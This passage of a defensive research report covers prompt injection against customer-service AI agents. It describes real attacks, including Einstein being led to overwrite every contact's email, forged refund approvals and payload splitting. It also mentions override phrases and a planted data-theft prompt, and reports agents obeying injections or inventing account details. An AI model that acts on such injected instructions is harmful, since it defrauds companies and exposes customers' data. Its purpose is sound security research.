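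According to *Pwn the Enterprise*, Zenity's own account, Microsoft paid an $8,000 reward and the injection no longer works. That fix deals with one attack, but a narrower permission would have limited the damage from any injection, however it was worded. If the look-up tool had returned only the record of a customer who had proved their identity, the attacker would have got one record at most.

Zenity also found more than 3,500 Copilot Studio agents on the public internet. According to Mitchell, Zenity warned that these agents remain open to similar attacks, but finding an agent doesn't show that an attack on it would succeed.

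In a second Zenity demonstration, the attacker submitted malicious support cases through a public web form. When a sales employee later asked Salesforce's assistant, Einstein, about open cases, Einstein replaced the email addresses of all the company's contacts with an address the attacker had chosen. Answering a question about open cases doesn't require permission to edit contacts, let alone all of them at once.

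### Flaws with no suspicious wording

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire (2026), in *Hacking AI customer service agents*, describe a different set of weaknesses. De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, earned more than $50,000 in a few weekends by reporting flaws in companies' agents. Many of the flaws concerned who the agent thought it was talking to:

- **Sender identity.** Some agents believed whatever sender an email named. In other cases, the software that authenticated the email and the agent that looked up the account relied on different parts of the message, so an attacker could pass the check as themselves and receive someone else's data.
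- **Parsing.** Two programs interpreted the same email address differently, with a similar result.
- **Verification codes.** An agent limited how often someone could guess a code, but the attacker could get extra attempts.
- **Forged approval.** A support system displayed text from the attacker's email as an earlier message from its own staff. The agent treated it as permission for a $4,200 refund.
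- **Knowledge base.** An agent cited a public forum comment as if it were the company's own documentation.

A gate that looks for hostile wording would find little in many of these messages. A request for a billing statement, for example, is ordinary except that the sender isn't the account holder. This is a good reason to check facts outside the conversation.

De Ceukelaire's write-up also shows that fixed rules aren't automatically safe. Much of the faulty software was conventional code for authenticating email, reading addresses and counting guesses. A tool that correctly restricts each customer to their own data still fails if the company misidentifies the customer. Human approval can fail too, since De Ceukelaire found ways to show a reviewer a harmless version of a message while the agent read another. He doesn't report how many agents resisted him, so his findings can't be used to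 estimate how common these flaws are.

### A refund request, check by check

A customer might ask a shop's agent to refund $240 for headphones to a new card and say that a manager has approved it. Even if the model treats the whole message as true, software outside the model can still stop or correct the refund.

The shop has to establish who is asking before the agent sees any orders. *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, includes a utility company's billing agent that asks for an account number, a full name and one further detail, such as a postcode. A verification tool checks whether these match and blocks further attempts after three failures. Every account tool denies access until verification succeeds, and then uses the verified account, whatever account number the model supplies. But personal details are fairly weak proof of identity. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire report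 one account takeover that only required guessing the last four digits of a US Social Security number. The shop would do better to use the customer's existing sign-in.

The order tool then takes the customer's identity from the sign-in, so it finds the headphones only if this customer bought them. If an injection makes the model look up another customer's order, the tool returns nothing.

Next, the refund tool compares the new card with the payment record. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a similar case in which a customer paid with a gift card and wants $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so the software rejects the first attempt and returns the reason. The agent explains it, and the customer accepts a refund to the gift card. In the headphones case, the money would go back to the card the customer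 paid with.

The claim about the manager is easier to check here than at an input gate, which processes only the customer's message. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, distinguishes approved requests from fraudulent ones by what is in the customer's account. A legitimate $75 store credit has a matching entry that records the approved amount and delivery email, while the attacker has no such entry. The shop's software can look for the manager's approval in the same way and ignore what the customer says about it.

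The refund amount needs its own limit. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, so the payment system should enforce the threshold. If the shop's limit is $100, the request for a $240 refund goes to an employee. The limit should also cover the total for each order and each customer, or an attacker could ask for three refunds of $80.

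OpenAI suggests judging an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most serious thing it can finish before someone or something else has to decide. For this agent, that is a $100 refund to a card the customer has already used. The employee who decides on the larger refund should see the order, amount and destination from the shop's records, because the customer's email could contain a forged approval. A customer who lied about the manager receives what an honest customer would have received.

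### Keeping the plan away from untrusted text

These checks examine one action at a time. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, protects the whole sequence of actions by hiding outside text from the model that plans it. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison for two separate models, as he explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). It works as follows:

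1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter runs the program and stores what the tools return. The planning model never reads those results.
3. When the program needs a detail from free text, a second model extracts it. This "quarantined" model has no tools.
4. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses that information to decide whether to allow the call.

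If a customer asks for a refund on "the item in the email I forwarded", the program fetches the email, extracts the item's name, finds the order and refunds it. An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step that changes the delivery address, because the planning model finished the program without seeing the email. But the instruction could still make the quarantined model extract the wrong item's name. Willison's original design had this weakness, and DeepMind added the fourth step to address it.

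CaMeL is much better suited to indirect injection than to direct injection. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL trusts the user's prompt. If a dishonest customer asks for a forbidden refund, the planning model may write a program that issues it, and only a policy on the refund tool can stop it.

Tests suggest that separating the plan reduces successful attacks but makes agents less useful. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) split the tasks in the AgentDojo test environment among teams of agents. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. Most of that improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time on Claude Fable 5 and never on GPT-5.5, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that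 stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL relied on one agent passing outside text to another, which treated it as a trusted request. A company whose reception agent hands customers to a billing agent could have the same problem. When Peters-Gill and colleagues sent instructions and outside data through separate channels, no attack worked. On a different set of professional tasks, ordinary CaMeL reduced task success by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

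These limits reduce task completion more for small models that a company might run itself. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL on 15 open-weight models, most with 12 billion parameters or fewer. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 24.9% of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4% without a defence. The models often couldn't write a program that ran. Their alternative, CapLite, fixes the list of actions before reading any outside text, and requires recipients and amounts to match values in the user's request. No attack succeeded, but the agents still completed only 28.1% of ordinary tasks. CapLite also relies on the user being honest, so a dishonest customer could satisfy its rule by stating the amount they want.

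*The Framing Gap* (2026) found a smaller loss of usefulness in an easier setting. A CaMeL-style split blocked all 80 reworded injections, while a model trained to resist injection let 32.5% through. The split preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, but this was measured on ten simple page summaries, where the plan doesn't depend on what the page contains.

### LEANGUARD: checking each call against formal rules

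CaMeL checks each tool call against its policies when the call happens. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this makes some rules hard to express, such as requiring the agent to resolve every ticket before finishing. Their extension checks the whole plan before any tool runs. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) keeps a history of the conversation's events and checks each call against it. Its rules are written in Lean 4, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

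When the model proposes a tool call, LEANGUARD intercepts it and collects facts from the company's database and its own log. Text inside a tool result never counts as evidence. The call goes ahead only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one rule permits this kind of action.
- The call meets every requirement that applies, such as that the customer owns the order.
- No rule forbids it.
- The software could evaluate every relevant rule without an error, so missing data leads to a denial.

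Rules can refer to past actions, such as by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it or by allowing only one exchange per order. LEANGUARD also logs an approved action before the tool runs, so an agent that gets no response can't repeat a single-use payment. A customer's confirmation applies only to the exact action they saw, and only once.

Sankar and colleagues illustrate this with a retail exchange. Text hidden in a tool result tells the agent to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card and states that the customer has agreed. LEANGUARD denies the call because the card isn't on the account and there is no record that the customer confirmed. It returns the failed rules with a hint, the agent asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through.

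Sankar and colleagues proved that the software applies its rules exactly as they are formally defined, but not that the rules are the right ones. An AI tool drafted the rules from written policies and people corrected them. If both missed a rule, the proof would not reveal the omission.

#### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

The main security test used DTap, a collection of simulated workplaces for testing attacks on agents, with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. Each cell shows the rate without LEANGUARD, then with it.

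| Setting | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven domains | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% | 53.1% → 12.5% |
| Customer service | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% | 71.1% → 29.0% |
| Telecom | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% | 75.1% → 75.3% |

The last column is needed to interpret the other two. Sankar and colleagues gave the agents permission to read records but not to change them, so LEANGUARD blocked legitimate bookings and emails along with malicious ones. They acknowledge that this overstates the protection a working agent would get. Telecom lost nothing because its ordinary tasks rarely required changing a record. The customer-service figures omit unscored episodes, 228 without LEANGUARD and 319 with it, mostly because the conversation became too long for the model.

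A second benchmark, τ²-bench, is a better guide to how much realistic rules reduce task success. It has no deliberate attacks, and its simulated customers ask retail, airline and telecom agents for help that often involves changing records. The agents made at least 33 forbidden changes across 1,390 conversations without LEANGUARD, and none when it enforced 45 rules, as its design guarantees. Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% with LEANGUARD, a difference that could be due to chance, but in retail it fell from 73.9% to 66.0%.

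Explaining denials raised overall task success somewhat, from 68.9% when LEANGUARD reported only that a call had not run. Sankar and colleagues later tested whether Lean could correct denied calls without the model. It found an acceptable correction for 88 of the 252 calls with a wrong detail, usually within milliseconds, and 64 of those corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. Agents evidently get refund destinations wrong even without an attack, so a refund rule would be useful even to a shop that is never attacked.

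### What limits cost and what they leave open

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes limits as a trade-off between usefulness and security, according to Willison (2025). Its designs, by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. A support agent loses less usefulness this way than a general assistant, since it needs only a short list of actions. But strict rules can fail genuine customers with unusual problems. If an agent can refund only the original card, a customer who has closed that card is sent to a human queue, which the company was using the agent to avoid.

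Someone also has to write the rules and update them when the shop's policies change. The paper that introduced CaMeL lists this as a drawback, along with the risk that people who see too many approval requests will approve everything. OpenAI warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can push people towards tools with less oversight.

A more basic objection is that an agent can do harm without calling a forbidden tool. None of the 289 attacks that succeeded against LEANGUARD on DTap changed a record. In customer service, they included false statements about company policy and abusive messages. Among customer-service and travel attacks that needed only a reply, the success rate fell from 41.0% to 30.2%, a much smaller drop than for attacks overall. Meta likewise says its Rule of Two doesn't prevent misinformation in an agent's response. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the tools can withhold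 account details from an unverified caller but can't stop the model from inventing some.

Limits can still prevent some harmful replies. For example, a rule against outside links, like the one Blue41 recommended after the bunq attack, would block harmful links, though it would also remove some useful ones. A company can keep the model from leaking passwords or confidential discounts by leaving them out of the system prompt, though the rest of the prompt could still leak.

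False promises are harder to prevent with fixed rules because an agent can word a refund promise in many ways. Catching them requires checking the meaning of each reply, as Uber's Persona Guardrail does, which means relying again on a filter that can be wrong. The payment system may block the promised $240, but the customer still has the promise in writing from the company's agent.

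## The case for training the model to resist

An agent that refused to take the customer's word for the manager's approval would not promise the $240. The main reason to train the model itself is that training protects what the agent tells customers as well as what it does with tools.

The argument for training the main model to resist is that it has the context to recognize an attack. Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is, and a note in the order record reads "Send the replacement to 14 Mill Lane." Warehouse staff write notes like that every day. The note is an attack only if an outsider wrote it and nobody asked for a replacement. A gate on tool results may receive the note without the conversation, and a permission check may receive only the proposed shipment. The main model receives the operator's rules, the customer's question and the note together, so it has the best chance of detecting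 that a new shipment is unrelated to the question. A monitor such as Meta's AlignmentCheck can receive much of the same material, but an attacker can try to fool it in the same way because it is also a language model.

The agent can't protect itself by ignoring outside text. Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSim2Real*, point out that a web page with a planted instruction also holds the values and buttons the agent needs. Their goal is "task-preserving robustness", meaning the agent finishes the user's task despite the planted instruction.

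Even with the whole conversation in context, a model can't distinguish a real approval from an invented one unless it can look the approval up.

### Whose instructions count

The instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a model's input. The model's developer comes first and sets limits that nobody else can lift. The operator comes next, through the system prompt, followed by the user, who here is the customer. Tool results, web pages and files come last, and the model may use facts from them but should not follow instructions in them. In a direct injection, the customer's instructions conflict with the operator's, and in an indirect injection, instructions in a document conflict with the customer's.

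Developers teach the ranking through examples. Hashmi and colleagues trace the approach to a 2024 paper by Wallace and colleagues, who trained a model to ignore lower-ranked instructions. SecAlign, a later method, uses examples that each contain a legitimate instruction, an injected one and a response to each, and trains the model to prefer the response to the legitimate instruction. A related method, StruQ, uses reserved delimiters to separate instructions from data. Developers also have to include documents in the training examples whose contents the model should use, or the model may learn to distrust everything it reads.

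The hierarchy helps a customer-facing agent only if the operator has stated a rule. If the system prompt has no rule about refunds to new cards, the model has nothing to rank above a customer's request for such a refund. The model also has to identify the source of each text correctly, and Ye and colleagues found that a text's wording can override the markers around it.

Another weakness is that these methods use injections written before training begins. Hashmi and colleagues cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers tailored their text to the trained models and got past both StruQ and Meta's version of SecAlign.

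### Training against an attacker that also learns

Adversarial training replaces the fixed examples with an attacking model. The attacker generates injections, the target model attempts its task despite them, and the developer trains the target on the injections that worked. The attacker then generates new injections against the improved target, and the cycle repeats.

Hashmi and colleagues used this method on a small web agent, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters. They didn't build any websites for the training. After each of the agent's actions, another model predicted what the next page would contain, including any notice the attacker wanted to plant there. A separate judge model decided whether the agent had completed its task. Training had two stages of three rounds each:

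1. **Practice without attacks.** A third model wrote tasks for the agent and earned the most for those the agent solved about half the time. Tasks that the agent always or never solves teach it nothing.
2. **Practice under attack.** The attacker picked a moment in a successful run and an instruction to insert. The software replayed the run to that point and let the agent continue. The attacker earned a reward only if the run now failed, so it got no credit for mistakes the agent would have made anyway. The agent then trained on a mixture of new attacks, attacks from earlier rounds and ordinary tasks.

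In one test, a planted notice told the agent to click a forbidden "Reset all" button. The untrained agent clicked it, while the trained agent completed the form without clicking it, even though the notice was visible for five actions.

The table shows the share of 150 form-filling tasks that the agent completed.

| Attacker | Before training | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 79.3% | 81.3% |
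| Attackers from the training | 48.1% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3, new to the agent | 23.0% | Not tested | 30.7% |

The agent became harder to attack without becoming less useful. About two thirds of the gain against the training attackers came in stage 1, before the agent was exposed to any injections. This suggests that practice at the job helps an agent stay on task. Stage 1 isn't essential, though, because an agent that skipped it still reached 57.0% under attack. An untrained Qwen model with 9 billion parameters also reached 57.0%, so the training improved resistance about as much as doubling the model's size.

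Kimi K3 is the more demanding test because it is a far more capable model and took no part in the training. Hashmi and colleagues report a 33.6% relative improvement against it, or 7.7 percentage points in absolute terms. Most of that gain came in the first round of stage 2. The trained agent still failed more than two thirds of its tasks against Kimi K3, which could plant only one injection per task.

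These numbers measure how often tasks failed, not how often attackers achieved their goals, and some injections may have made a task impossible. The judge model read the same untrusted pages as the agent, so they could have fooled it. Hashmi and colleagues tested the stage 1 agent in a real browser without attacks, where its success rate rose from 25.6% to 44.4%. They have not tested the attack-trained agent there, so the evidence for its resistance comes only from simulation.

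### Why the number of attempts matters

Developers increasingly test their models against attackers that adapt. Many use Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat explains that Shade changes its approach after each failure. Gray Swan also holds public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one of them, and their team includes staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and government AI institutes in the US and UK.

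Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, varied widely with the conditions. According to VentureBeat, 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment all failed, even without safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts got through 78.6% of the time. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

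A one-attempt rate measures how often a single attack attempt works, while a many-attempt rate measures how often at least one of several works, so it rises with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have grown to about 38% after ten and 99% after 100. It grew more slowly, probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. Two models with the same one-attempt rate could therefore differ greatly after 100 attempts, so there is no reliable way to convert one rate into the other.

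A success rate can be ambiguous even when the number of attempts is reported. Digital Applied (2026) gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5 in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. If that is a share of all attempts, the attacker succeeded about 0.8 times per scenario on average. If it is a share of scenarios, all 200 attempts failed in almost every scenario.

A company should look for the rate measured at the number of tries closest to what its own attackers get. A customer in a chat can often send dozens of messages for free, but someone who plants text in payment descriptions has to pay for each transfer and then wait for the victim to ask about it.

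#### Results from 2026

Newer models do much better on these tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, released in July, in 129 browser scenarios. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic ran the coding and computer-use tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, so those results reflect the model's own resistance.

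Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios is impressive but doesn't prove the model is immune. By a common statistical rule of thumb, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, even if future attacks resemble those in the test.

The Gray Swan benchmark results for OpenAI and Google are older, from late 2025. Rivals of Opus 4.5 such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro then had attack success rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's models seem to have improved since, as GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests.

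An adaptive attacker can still do better than a fixed attack, as shown by results for Beam, an open-weight model that the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one fixed attack, a message in a tool result that poses as the user. With no defensive prompt, the attack succeeded in 3.1% of episodes in one test environment and 3.6% in another. Reflection also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with Shade, allowing up to 200 attempts per scenario. Across indirect injection and three other kinds of misuse, individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts eventually succeeded in most scenarios.

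### Direct injection in customer service

All of these tests put the injection in something the agent reads. Zhang's benchmark from December 2025 has the customer type it, which makes it more relevant to refund fraud, although newer models have since replaced the five it covers. After adjusting for the type of business and the judge model, Zhang estimated these success rates for a single message:

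| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 26.5% |
| GPT-5 | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0% |
| GPT-4o | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.5% |

The type of business made an even bigger difference than the model. Attacks on an airline's agent succeeded about 56% of the time, compared with 28% for a hotel front desk, 13% to 17% for a bank, a car dealer and a shopping hotline, and 2% to 6% for a healthcare portal, a housing service and a second-hand marketplace. Each business faced only ten attack scripts on average, so these figures may partly reflect how Zhang wrote each scenario. They still suggest that a company can't assume a model's general score applies to its own agent.

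Zhang also compared five families of attack:

- **Payload splitting** (26.2%) breaks a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts and asks the agent to combine them.
- **Adversarial suffixes** (19.3%) add pressure or extra conditions at the end of a message.
- **Role play** (12.3%) gives the agent a persona with different obligations.
- **Obfuscation** (12.3%) hides the request with encoding or odd formatting.
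- **Instruction manipulation** (10.2%) tells the agent outright to ignore its earlier instructions.

The attack family that pattern rules catch most easily was the least successful. Payload splitting worked best, and its separate parts may contain nothing suspicious for a rule to match. This supports putting some of the defence in the model, which has to combine the parts before it can act on them. However, Zhang scored only the first reply, so the benchmark doesn't show what happens when a customer spreads the parts over several messages or keeps arguing after a refusal.

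### Encountering an injection and obeying it

An indirect injection can fail because the agent never reads it or because the model resists it. Its chance of success is the chance that the agent reads the text multiplied by the chance that it then follows the text, and training changes only the second of these.

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) measured both. The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, and had 20 office tasks, each with a planned sequence of three tools. Rashidi placed an injection in the result of the first, second or third tool and counted the attack as successful only if the agent made a tool call containing the attacker's target, such as an email address.

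| Injection in | Runs that reached it | Of those, runs that obeyed | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 18 (67%) | 60% |
| Second tool result | 7 of 20 (35%) | 4 of 7 (57%) | 20% |
| Third tool result | 7 of 20 (35%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 10% |

The overall rate fell by two thirds between the first and second positions, but mostly because the agent often finished before calling the second tool. When a user asked about the week's meetings, for example, the agent read the calendar and answered without opening the contact list, which contained the injection. The samples are too small to show whether the agent also got better at resisting later injections.

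Rashidi then ran the same tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, and no attack succeeded. When the injection was in the first tool result, Haiku resisted it in all 11 runs in which it used a tool. In the other nine runs it used no tools, so it never encountered the injection. In one of those, it described the user's meetings without opening the calendar. An agent that behaves this way scores perfectly on security while failing at its job, so attack success rates need to be read alongside a measure of completed tasks. Reflection gives the same warning about Nemotron 3 Ultra, which few attacks succeeded against but which completed only 21.7% of ordinary tasks in one test.

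Once the customer asked about recent payments, the bunq assistant was nearly certain to encounter the two-cent transfer, so the attack's success depended almost entirely on whether the model followed the injected instructions.

### Companies that use someone else's model

Most companies rent the model behind their agent and can't retrain it. When the developer releases a new version, these companies get its weaknesses along with its improvements. If they find an injection that works, they may have to wait months for a model that resists it.

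The usual reply is that new versions have been getting better at resisting injection. Besides the gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6. In Reflection's tests, the fixed attack succeeded 17.9% of the time against DeepSeek V4 Flash in one environment and never against V4.1 Flash. A company can benefit from this research by upgrading its model, even if it does no such research itself.

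The trend isn't dependable enough to skip testing, though. In Zhang's benchmark, GPT-5 gave in to customers more than twice as often as the older GPT-4o. A new version can also improve in one way and get worse in another. Opus 5.5 matched or beat its predecessor on injection, but it refused malicious requests in agent settings least often of the models Anthropic evaluated. The gains from Anthropic and DeepSeek also come from tests of indirect injection, so a company worried about refund fraud would need to run its own tests of direct injection before switching.

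Companies still have some control because they can choose between models, which differ widely in how well they resist attacks. In one of Reflection's environments, the same fixed attack had success rates ranging from 0% against Kimi K3 to 43.4% against Inkling 1T. A company that runs a small open-weight model can also train it. One round of stage 1 in AdvSim2Real took two high-end graphics processors about 21 hours, although Hashmi and colleagues didn't measure the cost of the whole process.

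A company can also write part of the hierarchy into its own system prompt. Reflection tested a short policy telling the agent that tool results are data and that only the user's request should direct its actions. In the same environment, attack success fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 3.1% to 0.3% for Beam. The share of ordinary tasks completed changed by about five percentage points or less for every model. That is a large benefit from a short policy, but the attack was the same in every episode, and its author had not seen the policy. Because the policy has the agent take direction only from the user, a company would have to reword it to defend against customers who are themselves the attackers.

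## How often customer-facing agents are attacked

The value of each of these defences depends partly on how often attacks happen. Screening is worthwhile only if attacks are fairly common, because a gate blocks some genuine customers even when nobody is attacking. In the invented month used earlier, the gate stopped 2,000 genuine messages and 400 injections, or five genuine messages for each injection. With a hundredth as many attacks, it would stop about 500 genuine messages for each injection. Limits on tools depend less on the attack rate, since a $100 cap on refunds is useful even if there is only one serious attacker a year. A company that relies on the model's training also needs to know how persistent its attackers are, because a model that resists one attempt may fail after 100.

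The most useful figure would be the number of injections per million customer conversations. Uber is well placed to estimate it, but Pal and colleagues published their gate's error rates and not how many attacks it receives. The larger studies count other things. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched web pages for planted instructions, and Google repeated a similar search over several months. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) set up decoy model servers and recorded the requests that arrived. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) looked for weaknesses in customer-service chatbots on public websites but didn't count attacks.

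| Source | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Web pages containing an injection | 1.2 billion web addresses | 9,676, or about 8 per million |
| Google | Growth in malicious injections on web pages | Monthly crawls of 2 to 3 billion pages | Up 32% in three months, with no totals |
| Elzer and colleagues | Requests to decoy servers | No genuine traffic to compare with | 290,887 in 84 days |
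| Kaya and colleagues | Online shops whose chatbots took in text from outsiders | A random sample of shops | About 13% |

### Injections on the public web

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for typical injection phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. They collected these phrases from research papers and security reports, then swapped in alternative words to produce a list of 3,963.

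The search produced 27,860 matches, but many came from tutorials and articles about prompt injection. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often in groups of near-identical cases, and kept 12,075 as attacks. Google also found that most of its matches were harmless, so it had its Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on the page, and then had people check the results.

The confirmed injections came from 285 websites out of 24.8 million. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because the search missed injections in images, in other languages and in unfamiliar wording. The archive also contains few pages that require a login, where a lot of customer support takes place.

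#### Who wrote them

| Author | Injections | Pages | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| The website's operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as employers posting job adverts | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| Users, for example in comments | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

The last row most closely matches a stranger posting a shop review or a help-centre comment. Users wrote very few of the injections but accounted for 28% of the affected websites. An operator can put one instruction on thousands of pages with a single change, which inflates the other counts. For a company worried about outsiders, 81 websites is therefore a better guide than 220 injections. That is still a tiny share of the 24.8 million sites, but many of them don't let visitors post anything, so the rate among sites that do must be higher.

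Attack rates also varied by type of business. They were higher for shopping sites and phone companies, even among some of the more popular websites, and fairly low for banks and airlines.

#### What they were for

Khodayari and colleagues classified injections by purpose after adding more from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. Some injections had more than one purpose. The most common, in 8,894 cases, was disruption, usually by telling the AI to output nonsense such as random numbers. There were 4,093 instructions not to reuse personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 attempts to expose bots, for example by asking any AI to include a particular word in its answer. The injections also included 1,521 attempts to promote a product, a page or a job candidate.

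Only 13 injections tried to steal data, and 157 contained destructive commands, such as deleting database tables. Khodayari and colleagues judged from the wording that both kinds were aimed mainly at customer-support agents. Together they make up about 1% of the collection.

Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search-engine manipulation and attempts to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft looked like experiments by website owners. The 32% increase Google reported from November 2025 to February 2026 covers only the malicious category. Without the underlying counts, we can't tell whether that means a few dozen extra pages or several thousand. Google expects attacks to grow in number and sophistication, but it sells security services and would benefit if companies shared that expectation.

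These counts also include many old injections. Of the affected pages that had an archived copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Finding the same injection again in a later scan doesn't mean there was a new attack.

#### Are most attacks crude?

54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common one, an instruction to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Khodayari and colleagues conclude that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates, which suggests at first glance that pattern rules could work well.

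But the study searched for known phrases, so it would have missed attacks worded differently, such as the carefully written bunq payment description. It shows that thousands of crude injections exist and that people copy them. The argument for simple gates depends on crude injections outnumbering careful ones, and the study can't show that.

#### How often they worked

Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the affected page in four forms, asked for a summary, and checked whether the model followed the injection instead.

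| Form of the page | Followed the injection | Ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The injections succeeded in 81 of the 5,200 runs, or about 1.6%. Small models did worst, following 8% of the injections in plain text. The low rates for HTML and full responses are partly misleading because many pages were too long for the models to process.

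Plain text probably helps the attacker because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden. The HTML shows that a sentence was white on a white background or sat in a comment that browsers don't display. Without the code, the sentence looks like any other. A company that converts its help pages to plain text before giving them to an agent removes the same clues.

Detecting an injection didn't always protect the model either. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

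Multiplying the 1.6% by the share of affected pages would not give the risk for support agents, because a support agent reads a small set of pages and records chosen by the company, many of which outsiders can't edit. A support agent may also have tools, whereas this test measured only the text of a summary.

### Decoy model servers

Elzer and colleagues studied direct attacks on Ollama, free software for running language models on your own computer. Thousands of Ollama servers are open to anyone on the internet. The researchers built a honeypot, a decoy that imitates such a server and records what visitors do, and ran four copies from 29 June to 20 September 2026. Two were in a commercial data centre and two on a university network. None ran a language model, so the replies were fixed or followed simple rules.

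About 79% of the requests were only for information about what software or models the server had. Another 56,063 were to use a model, and more than half of those contained simple arithmetic, such as 7 times 8. Elzer and colleagues think these were automated checks of whether the server worked and which model it was running.

They included real attacks. Some visitors tried to install cryptocurrency-mining software, and others tried to read password files. One tried to create a model with a built-in prompt to ignore all earlier instructions and send user data to an outside address. In 27 requests, visitors tried to plant a message asking for a Bitcoin donation.

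Elzer and colleagues don't give a separate count of prompt injections. The closest category is requests for information about the model or the system it ran on, which made up 1.4% of all requests (4,148 prompts). Some of these were attempts to extract secrets, but others were people asking which model they had reached, so the 1.4% can't be used as an injection rate.

The number of requests is also a poor measure of the number of attackers. The typical address sent a decoy two or three requests, while one address sent 63,690, more than a fifth of the study's total. A company that counts each message as an attack could similarly overestimate how many people are attacking its agent if one customer sends many messages.

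A support chat differs from these servers in almost every respect that affects attack rates. The decoys had no real customers, so nobody can calculate what share of normal traffic was hostile. They also had no refunds to give or customer accounts to open. Many visitors seemed to want free computing power rather than $240 for headphones. The researchers saw no indirect injection, which is unsurprising because the decoys didn't read emails or web pages.

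The study does show that people find open model servers without advertising. Each decoy received about 870 requests a day on average. A company that connects a model to a public address should expect automated probing, even if little of it contains an injection.

### Chatbots that visitors could attack

Of the available studies, the one by Kaya and colleagues comes closest to covering customer-facing agents. They examined 17 plugins that add a chatbot to a website and found them on 10,417 sites in an August 2024 crawl. They left out Zendesk, Tidio and Intercom, which larger companies tend to use, so the results mainly describe small businesses. When they checked 200 of the sites, only 125 had a working chatbot. Some of the others had run out of OpenAI credit.

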